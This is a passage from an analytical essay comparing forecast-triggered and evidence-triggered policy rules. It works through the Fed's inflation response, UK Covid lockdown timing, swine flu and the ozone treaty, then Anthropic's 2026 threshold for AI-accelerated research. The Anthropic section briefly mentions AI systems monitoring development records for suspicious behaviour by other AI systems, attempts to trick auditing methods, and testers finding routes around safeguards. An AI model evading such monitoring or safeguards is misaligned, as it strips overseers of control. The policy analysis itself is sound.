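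The three AI Futures Project forecasts are 26 months apart at the median but five months apart at the 10 percent point. Their closeness there is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because all three forecasters adjusted the results of the same model. Forecasters outside the group disagree far more about the median. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He has long argued that full automation is further off than many AI researchers expect.

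If a policy trigger is based on the median forecast, using Erdil's forecast rather than the AI Futures Project's moves the trigger by a decade or more. But Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A policy triggered by a 10 percent chance of such AI before 2029 would therefore already have been triggered under either forecast.

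## Four past decisions: inflation, a pandemic, a vaccine and the ozone layer

Few AI triggers have fired so far, so most of the evidence about such rules comes from other fields. For decades, central banks and health authorities have had to choose between forecasts and observed signals, and economists, historians and public inquiries have examined some of their choices closely. The US central bank and the British government waited for evidence, and critics say that both acted late. The US government vaccinated 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone before anyone had proved the damage, and the warning proved correct.

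### US inflation, 2020 to 2022

Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), and later its chair, compared the two kinds of rule in *The Logic of Monetary Policy* (2004). He called them simple feedback and forecast-based policy. Under a simple feedback policy, a central bank sets its interest rate from a few current figures, mainly inflation and output. Under a forecast-based policy, it predicts how the economy would respond to several plans over the next six to eight quarters and picks the most promising one, repeating the exercise at every meeting.

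The best-known simple feedback policy is the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap + normal real rate

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its full-employment level, and the normal real rate is the usual interest rate minus inflation. Researchers have found simple rules that work fairly well in many models of the economy, which is useful because nobody knows which model is right.

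The main argument for forecasts is that interest rates take a long time to affect prices, so a central bank that waits for inflation to rise responds to a problem that has already grown. Forecasters can also allow for changes that a formula misses. In the mid-1990s the Fed noticed that productivity was growing faster and let the economy grow more than it would have based on past experience. Critics replied that policymakers tend to overestimate what they know. Bernanke didn't say which side was right, but observed that the leading central banks relied mostly on forecasts.

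Forecasts become less useful at longer horizons. *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2003) compared rules in five models of the economy. The rules that worked well across models responded to the inflation forecast for one year ahead and the current output gap, and changed the interest rate gradually. Rules with longer horizons were less reliable and could allow several possible inflation paths, depending on what people happened to expect.

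The Fed's forecasts had also produced false alarms. It raised its rate nine times between December 2015 and December 2018, partly because it expected low unemployment to push up prices, yet inflation stayed below the 2 percent target for most of that time. In September 2020 the Fed promised to keep its rate near zero until employment reached its maximum level and inflation had risen to 2 percent and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. Apart from the last condition, which required a short forecast, this was a trend-triggered rule.

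Inflation passed 2 percent in March 2021 by the Fed's preferred measure. The Fed first raised its rate on 16 March 2022, when inflation was above 6 percent. Little of that year's delay was due to detection, because the figures came out within weeks. The Fed was waiting for employment to recover, and it wanted to wind down its bond purchases first, which took from November to March. Rate rises need a year or more to take full effect, so the total lag was about two years. Inflation peaked at about 7 percent in June 2022, and by July 2023 the Fed had raised its rate above 5 percent.

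A forecast-triggered rule might not have done much better. In June 2021, Fed policymakers' median forecast for 2022 inflation was 2.1 percent, but the actual rate was close to 6 percent. Many private forecasters also called the inflation temporary.

The Taylor rule shows how much the forecast mattered. Suppose the normal real rate was 0.5 percent and output was 2 percent below its full-employment level, a rough guess for mid-2021. The rule then gives an interest rate of 4.5 percent using the observed inflation of about 4 percent, and about 1.7 percent using the forecast of 2.1 percent. The actual rate was about 0.1 percent. Reacting to observed inflation would therefore have meant a much higher rate, but even the mistaken forecast justified a higher rate than the Fed's promise allowed.

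The median also left out warnings like that of Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, who argued in early 2021 that heavy government spending could set off high inflation. A rule triggered by a substantial chance of high inflation might have fired when a rule based on the median did not.

The Fed's defenders can argue that earlier rate rises would have changed little. Much of the inflation came from disrupted supply chains and, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, from higher energy and food prices. The Bank of England started raising its rate three months before the Fed, and British inflation still peaked higher, at about 11 percent, though the comparison is weak because Britain depended more on imported gas. US inflation later fell below 3 percent without a recession. Sharp rate rises in early 2021 could have raised unemployment when millions of people were still out of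 work.

In August 2025 the Fed dropped its plan to let inflation run above target to make up for earlier shortfalls. Its chair, Jerome Powell, said that acting in advance would probably be justified if a tight labour market threatened price stability. The Fed had chosen to rely less on forecasts in 2020 because of false alarms, and it partly returned to them after responding late to inflation.

### Covid-19 in spring 2020

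By around 12 March 2020, the UK had recorded 590 cases of Covid-19 and ten deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in November 2023 that people had struggled to grasp how soon such small numbers would become very large.

Deaths were a better guide to the size of the epidemic than confirmed cases, but they reflected infections from weeks earlier. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, put the median time from infection to death at about 23 days, mainly from records of 24,421 fatal cases. If 1 percent of infected people died, their distribution of times to death implies that ten deaths corresponded to about 15,000 infections at a five-day doubling time, or about 56,000 at a three-day one. Assuming that every death came 23 days after infection would give 24,000 and 200,000, which is too high because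 the first deaths in a growing epidemic are mostly of people who died quickly.

The government's scientific advisers had been assuming a doubling time of about five days. Their minutes first give a figure of about three days on 23 March, the day the government imposed a lockdown. So they had also been slow to establish the growth rate, on which any forecast depended.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* (2025), it was clear by 13 March 2020 that there were several times more cases than officials had thought, and that hospitals could be overwhelmed even if the spread were slowed. On 16 March the government asked people to isolate if they had symptoms and to keep their distance from others, and a week later it imposed a lockdown. In the ten days after 13 March, unchecked infections would have grown fourfold at a five-day doubling time and tenfold at a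 three-day one. The fourfold figure matches the growth during the total lag in the worked AI example.

Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, criticised all four UK governments in its *Module 2 Report* for failing to anticipate or plan for a lockdown. Researchers did have ideas for triggers. Imperial College London's *Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020) is dated 6 March, and ten days later the same group published simulations in which restrictions started when new intensive-care cases passed a weekly limit and stopped when they fell low enough. Such a trigger would have lagged the spread of the virus, because people reach intensive care well after infection.

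#### What a week was worth

The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. According to modelling, this would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020) summarises a preprint in which Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated the effect of starting US measures a week earlier. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reports results from modelling similar changes in China and Germany.

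The estimates are easier to compare as the doubling time that would produce the same difference.

| Country | Change in timing | Modelled effect | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Ten days later | 8.6 times as many cases | 3.2 days |
| Germany | Five days earlier or later | At least a threefold difference in cases | 3.2 days or less |
| United States | One week earlier | 55% fewer deaths | 6.1 days |
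| England | One week earlier | 48% fewer deaths | 7.4 days |

These models mostly turn a growth rate into a number of cases or deaths. The accuracy of each estimate depends on the assumption that the epidemic would have kept growing until the measures started.

Critics have challenged both the estimates and how people presented them. The Johns Hopkins review criticized the same US preprint for lumping all restrictions together and for results that applied mostly to dense cities. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order changed the time to the peak by only about a day overall, although regions that acted late took clearly longer to reach it.

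Ed Humpherson, who heads the UK's statistics regulator, wrote in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026) that the Inquiry overstated the certainty of the 48 percent reduction by saying that modelling had "established" it. The model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 deaths didn't measure the effect of the lockdown date alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that the wording was too definitive, but explained that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard. The Inquiry kept that finding.

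Wood and colleagues go further and doubt that lockdown reversed the first wave. They worked backwards from daily deaths to daily infections and found that infections in England had peaked before 23 March. A separate study, which asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun, suggested that the peak was slightly earlier still. The model behind the 48 percent showed infections rising until the eve of lockdown, but it let the trend in the contact rate change only at 12 chosen dates. When Wood and Wit refitted it with a flexible curve and reset several constants to published values, infections again peaked earlier. Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns made infections fall faster.

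If they are right, infections began to fall because of the advice of 16 March and people's own caution. Bringing both forward by a week, which is close to what the disputed model assumed, would also have saved lives. But people were partly reacting to news of deaths, and a government may not be able to bring that reaction forward.

Ministers also had to decide on the lockdown before deaths could show whether the advice was working. Of the people infected on 16 March who would eventually die, about half were still alive on 8 April. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that a fast-growing epidemic leaves effectively no time to learn about the disease before deciding.

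Faster measurement would have helped under either interpretation. In simulations in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80 percent, with slightly lighter restrictions on average. This is consistent with control theory, in which delay limits how well corrections can work.

By autumn 2020, testing had improved greatly, yet governments were late again. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, but didn't introduce a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. In England, the Inquiry found, a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the one that began on 5 November. This time most of the delay came from making the decision, which better measurement can't speed up. In 2021, with the Delta variant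 spreading, the four governments postponed reopenings so that more people could get vaccinated first.

A fair comparison must also include the cost of restrictions. Wood and colleagues estimate that the UK response cost about £1 trillion and saved at most 3 million years of life, which is more than ten times the price per year of life that the health service normally accepts. But that estimate covers the whole response, so it is little help in judging whether restrictions should have started a week earlier. If an earlier lockdown could have been shorter, as the Inquiry thinks possible, acting early might have reduced both deaths and the cost of restrictions.

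### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank had already written a pandemic trigger into bonds it sold in 2017. Investors would earn high interest, but if a serious outbreak met set conditions, they would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries. For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, the disease had to cause a set number of deaths in more than one country, and cases in the Bank's borrower countries had to be growing at a set rate.

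China reported the outbreak on 31 December 2019. On 17 April 2020, 108 days later and after about 150,000 recorded deaths worldwide, the firm that checked the bonds' conditions confirmed that the outbreak had met them. The bonds then paid about $196 million to 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each. The bonds had paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020, which killed more than 2,000 people, because too few died in any neighbouring country. A separate cash fund did help with that epidemic.

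The growth condition had its own detection lag. It relied on confirmed cases in poorer countries, many of which could do little testing, so the trigger was least sensitive where the money was meant to go.

The bonds needed a strict trigger because investors will take on such a risk only if they can check the conditions and those conditions rarely hold. A looser trigger would have paid sooner and more often, but the World Bank would have had to offer higher interest. However, the 12-week wait meant that no payment could arrive while an outbreak was small. If cases double every five days, they double almost 17 times in 12 weeks, so the money could only help with the aftermath.

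### Swine flu, 1976

In January and February 1976, soldiers fell ill with flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One left his sickbed for a forced march, then collapsed and died. According to WNYC Studios, tests found a swine flu virus of the same type as the one that caused the 1918 pandemic.

David Sencer, head of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), asked in March for a decision within two weeks. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. According to *Field Trials*, a chapter in a history of the programme, officials and manufacturers met the next day and agreed on about 200 million doses, with vaccination to start in July.

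Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a public-health researcher, wrote that history, *The Swine Flu Affair*. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, commissioned it and wrote the introduction. Vaccination began on 1 October 1976, six months after the announcement. No second outbreak had appeared by then, and none ever did.

The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. Doctors had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill. The Harvard Crimson reported several hundred cases. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated about one death for every two million people vaccinated, which implies about 20 deaths.

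#### How the planners reasoned

Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Reflections* sets out what went wrong. One of the government's vaccine advisers described the logic of their meeting on 10 March as a four-cell table, with or without a programme and with or without a pandemic. The only cell with avoidable harm was the one with a pandemic and no programme. In terms of the cost-loss rule, the advisers set the cost of a false alarm at zero, so any chance of a pandemic justified acting.

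They also didn't estimate that chance. Sencer's memo described a strong possibility, and he and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to give a number. Ford therefore had no way to judge whether months without another outbreak should change his mind. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted experts to state probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain the difference. For doctors who refused, they suggested a question that one adviser, Russell Alexander, had put to Sencer, which amounts to asking what evidence would make the planners change course and what they would do instead.

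#### Making a vaccine and using it

Sencer's memo treated ordering the vaccine and starting mass vaccination as a single decision. Manufacturers needed an early order because they had to prepare the virus and buy huge numbers of eggs to grow it in, but the decision to vaccinate could wait until the vaccine was ready. Neustadt and Fineberg would have ordered the vaccine and tied mass vaccination to an automatic trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. This is an early version of preparing on the basis of a forecast and waiting for evidence before acting.

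Whether their trigger would have worked depends on how fast the virus would have spread. Sceptical state officials said that, with the vaccine in hand, they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of another outbreak. That would have been enough in the 1957 pandemic, when the virus reached the United States around June and the main wave peaked in October. It might not have been enough for a faster virus. If infections doubled every five days, a second outbreak of 500 people would have grown to about 2 million infections by the end of the campaign, roughly 1 percent of the population. If they doubled every three days, the virus would have reached almost everyone before the campaign ended.

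Sencer's case is stronger than it looks in hindsight. The 1957 pandemic killed roughly 100,000 Americans. Suppose the vaccine could have prevented half that many deaths in a similar pandemic, and that vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 100 deaths. Vaccination would then save lives on average if the chance of such a pandemic was above 0.2 percent. In 2006 Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar defended the programme, arguing that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake.

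That calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, and it leaves out both the option of holding the vaccine in reserve and the loss of trust. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the CDC had staked its reputation on an unlikely event without considering the risk, so its next warning could look like another false alarm. The damage also spread to other flu vaccines. In February 1977 Califano had to decide whether to release stocks that the government had withheld because of the Guillain-Barré cases.

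The programme also shows that preparation can take longer when people have only a forecast to act on. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. In August, an outbreak of what became known as Legionnaires' disease alarmed the country, and Congress then solved the problem within a week. Some states still weren't ready six months after Ford's announcement because they saw no sign of swine flu. The preparation time M in a forecast-triggered rule may therefore be longer than it would be once people can see the danger.

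### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1992

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

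Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also stay in the air for decades or longer, so the damage would have continued for most of a lifetime even after an immediate ban.

The forecasts then changed repeatedly. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 percent. The United States and a few other countries had banned most CFC spray cans by then, but worldwide limits seemed less urgent. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising research and cooperation but setting no limits.

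Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. The loss had been growing for at least five years before they published their finding. The forecasts had missed the hole because the models left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds in the polar winter.

Governments agreed on limits in September 1987. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then required it to be 20 percent below those levels from July 1993 and 50 percent below from July 1998. The preamble describes these limits as precautionary measures.

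At the signing, nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Scientists were still flying research aircraft into it, and about two weeks later they announced that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was highest. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had left the hole out of their talks because its cause was still unknown.

#### Reassessments on a schedule

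The treaty let governments change its limits as the evidence changed. They had to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to appoint expert panels at least a year before each assessment. They could then tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote, if the countries voting in favour accounted for at least half of total consumption. The new limits would bind every member six months after formal notice, without each country having to ratify them. Stopping the 50 percent cut was harder, because it would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the countries, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted against it.

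Governments used the power at the first opportunity. In June 1990 they adopted *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), which tightened the limits on the basis of the scheduled assessments and took effect about eight months later, in March 1991. It replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 governments moved that date to 1996 for richer countries. According to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

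The treaty is a weaker example of a successful forecast trigger than it first appears. Thirteen years passed between the prediction and the treaty, and binding limits came only after observers had found the ozone hole. Waiting for proof of the cause would have delayed the signing by a few months at most. CFCs were also easy to regulate in some respects. A few companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of limits in 1986, with substitutes already in sight. The treaty also banned members from importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. A government that acted on an equally good forecast about a cheaper and more widely available technology might have achieved much less.

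### What separated good timing from bad

Four chosen cases can't show how often each kind of rule fails. People study these decisions because they went memorably well or badly, while a warning that led to a small precaution and then faded usually leaves little record. The table also depends on hindsight, and each outcome can be interpreted another way.

| Case | What set off the action | Lag | Outcome | Best counter-reading |
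|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation, 2020–2022 | Mainly observed inflation and employment | 12 months from 2% inflation to the first rise, then a year or more to take effect | Inflation reached about 7% | Supply problems caused much of it, and earlier rises could have cost jobs |
| Covid-19 in the UK, 2020 | Case estimates and models of hospital demand, with no trigger set in advance | At least 10 days to lockdown, or 2 to 3 doublings | A week's delay roughly doubled first-wave deaths in England, in one model | Infections may have peaked before lockdown |
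| Swine flu, 1976 | A forecast from one outbreak | No pandemic to measure from; 6 months from announcement to first vaccinations | About 20 deaths from the vaccine and lost trust | Even a small chance of a pandemic could justify the risk |
| Ozone layer, 1974–1992 | A forecast, then an observed hole | 15 years from prediction to the first worldwide limits | The ozone layer is expected to recover by 2040 to 2066 | Substitutes were close, and limits came after the hole |

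The outcomes depended on how fast the problem grew during the lag, as well as on the lag's length. The ozone negotiators took 15 years to get from a prediction to worldwide limits, but the concentration of the main CFCs in the air only about doubled in that time. Infections in Britain could have doubled two or three times in ten days. Arguing about evidence at the ozone negotiators' pace would have been disastrous in an epidemic.

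The ozone treaty also set dates for checking the forecast and gave governments a quick way to act on the result. The swine flu planners had neither. Officials reviewed the programme in June and July, but nobody had written down what finding would make them stop, so the continued absence of the disease changed nothing. The Fed had stated what would make it raise rates and had left itself room to change course if new risks appeared, but it had set no date or inflation figure at which it would give up the view that inflation was temporary.

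It also mattered which steps could be reversed. The Fed can cut a rate at its next meeting if it raised it too early, and a government can throw away a vaccine that nobody needs. But nobody can undo 40 million injections or remove CFCs from the stratosphere. The swine flu planners therefore had reason to wait for a second outbreak before starting injections, whereas each year of waiting to limit CFCs added gases that would last for decades.

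## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research in 2026

One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI that speeds up AI research. Either an observation or a forecast can trigger it, and in November 2026 a forecast did. Anthropic treats the ability to speed up AI research as dangerous partly because it could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

### What the threshold requires

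Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The threshold covers any model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also covers a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, for which three things have to hold:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capability improving at twice the earlier rate.
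2. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
3. Progress must seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

The word "expect" lets a forecast trigger the rule, but Anthropic specified no probability or date. A company that expects a doubling two years from now could declare the threshold met today or wait until the doubling is a month away.

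Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the fastest pace Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The other is the pace it would expect without that help. In its example, doubling the pace means that effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of ninefold.

Anthropic has changed the definition twice since it rewrote the policy in February. The July change addressed a case where AI tools make research much faster than it would be without them, but overall progress is steady or slowing because something else is holding it back. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, since the two effects could keep cancelling out. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and acknowledges that this has been hard to define in practice.

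### The August report and its private version

In an outside review in May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked an important possibility, that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully. METR recommended reporting evidence that would show progress sooner. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative response.

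The August report, which covered the period to 15 July, did include leading indicators. They pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic was fairly confident that other causes had produced the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

The less reassuring private version put Anthropic's central estimate just below a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year brings only 11 fewer days of old-pace progress than a full doubling would. METR thought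 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not. These statements are compatible, since someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the models had crossed the threshold would agree with both.

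### METR's estimate for October

On the same day, METR published a separate report on how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. About two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. The data included when each model became available to most staff, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

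Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. They wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence they could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

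Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

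In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. Mowshowitz collected the lower figures that Anthropic's system cards had given in the autumn.

| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, to 15 July | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 times |
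| Opus 5.5 system card, late September | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis of the index, October | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis with all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's jump and steeper trend | 1.63 times |

None of the central estimates in the table reaches 2, so a rule that required an observed doubling would probably not have been triggered by this evidence. But METR's interval for the index leaves about a 40 percent chance that the true figure was above 2, if the uncertainty on each side of 1.9 follows half a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under the cost-loss rule, that chance would justify having protections in place if a month of acting late is more than 1.5 times as bad as a month of acting early.

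#### Which baseline decides

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If METR's central figures are right, Anthropic meets its threshold against one of its two baselines but not the other. Suppose progress is twice as fast as in the past and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old one, so Anthropic is progressing only 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would without AI. With the same 80 percent share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI.

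This literal reading of the policy assumes that people can divide a speed-up neatly into shares, but it shows how two careful readers could disagree. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version.

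#### How much faster the researchers have to work

Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't double progress. Cotra explains why with a simple model in which effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In Anthropic's example, each grows threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of growth into one, which is an 81-fold increase. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, training compute still grows threefold, so the gain from algorithms has to rise from 3 to 27. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one year.

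Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't change, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of the work done. If u is the factor by which AI multiplies that work, the overall pace compared with the old one is:

(1 + √u)/2

Doubling the pace therefore requires u = 9. Cotra allows for a range of about four to nine, and thinks the figure may now be around ten because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

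In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which would be a pace of 2.2 by the formula. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If the true speedup is half as large, the pace is 1.7. Such polls can still show a change before any benchmark does, because staff use a model while building the next one.

### Three versions of a securities filing

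Anthropic disclosed the determination in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned share sale. The United States requires companies to file a registration statement describing their risks before they sell shares to the public. *Form S-1* warned that Anthropic might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

Zinner compared the versions that followed. On 2 November, Anthropic added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's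 website.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, was dated a day earlier. Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two documents are consistent because the system card covered one model, while the filing covered where the company's research was heading.

In the filing, Anthropic said it relies on expectations because much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have built the better models. The definition of a doubling would add to the lag if the company applied it to observed results, because it compares one year's progress with two years at the old pace. If the pace suddenly doubled and stayed there, a 12-month average would take 12 months to show a doubling. If the pace tripled, the average would still take six months.

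### How late the determination was

The detection lag depends on when Anthropic crossed the threshold, which nobody knows. The table gives the time from three possible crossing dates to the determination on 10 November. The last two columns assume that the pace had exactly doubled and use the 81-fold yearly growth from Anthropic's example.

| If the crossing came | Lag | Same progress at the old pace | Growth in effective compute |
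|---|---|---|---|
| By 15 July, which METR finds plausible | At least 118 days | 7.8 months | 4.1-fold |
| On 1 October, the start of the month METR assessed | 40 days | 2.6 months | 1.6-fold |
| After 10 November, with a future model | None | None | None |

In the July case, effective compute grew about as much as Anthropic's earlier policies had allowed between full rounds of tests. Anthropic's index rose by about nine points over the same period, based on dprkay's reading that it rises by about 29 points a year. Most of the relevant researchers doubt that the July models had crossed the threshold, so a lag of weeks, or none, is more likely than one of four months.

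Anthropic's next risk report was due between mid-November and mid-February. If the company had waited for that report and it had confirmed an observed doubling, the determination would have come between four days and about three months later. At the doubled pace, effective compute would grow roughly threefold in three months. If the report had shown a 1.9-fold increase in the pace, it still wouldn't have triggered the rule.

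In August, Anthropic already thought it might have passed a factor of two, and it believed AI was helping to sustain the faster trend. If it had defined "expect" as a 30 percent chance within six months, it might well have made the determination then, 88 days earlier.

### What the trigger set off

Meeting the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing. In its policy, the company promises several measures of its own:

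- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers
- complete records of its AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems
- systematic assessments of its models' behaviour, including attempts to trick its own auditing methods
- internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes together
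- risk reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to keep out most state-backed attackers, but says it can't commit to them on its own. As of the November filing, it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

Anthropic had started some of this work well before the trigger fired. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set the goal for internal testers on 19 February, with a target date of 1 January 2027, and reached it on 6 October. The goal concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and the company measured its automated system against bug bounties that ran from April to September. The work took 229 days and ended five weeks before the determination on 10 November, because the company had worked to a date instead of waiting for the trigger.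 If Anthropic had begun only on 10 November and needed as long, it would have finished in late June 2027.

Whether an outside review is required may depend on which part of the threshold a company meets. Anthropic must get an external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers "highly capable" models, which it defines as models it concludes have crossed the threshold for automated research. Expecting future models to cross it doesn't clearly make any current model highly capable. Anthropic's promise to delay development applies only if it has built such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. That second condition is hard to meet when several companies are close to the frontier.

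### The delay in pretraining

The most visible restriction came 20 days later and went beyond those promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable, which gives testers some time with a model before it can help build its successor.

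The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because the company can keep improving its algorithms in the meantime and the delay doesn't apply to its competitors. A one-week postponement, for example, would offset about 6 percent of the 118-day lag that a mid-July crossing implies.

Anthropic's security staff can also use the six weeks. If they finish a protection that would otherwise have come after the next model, that model goes without it for up to six weeks less, even if the delay barely slows the industry. Nobody outside the company can yet judge how much of the security work will be ready by January.

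Anthropic is also considering more general limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap calls for a policy framework by that date on how fast AI development should go. The plan came three weeks before the determination.

### A company judging its own forecast

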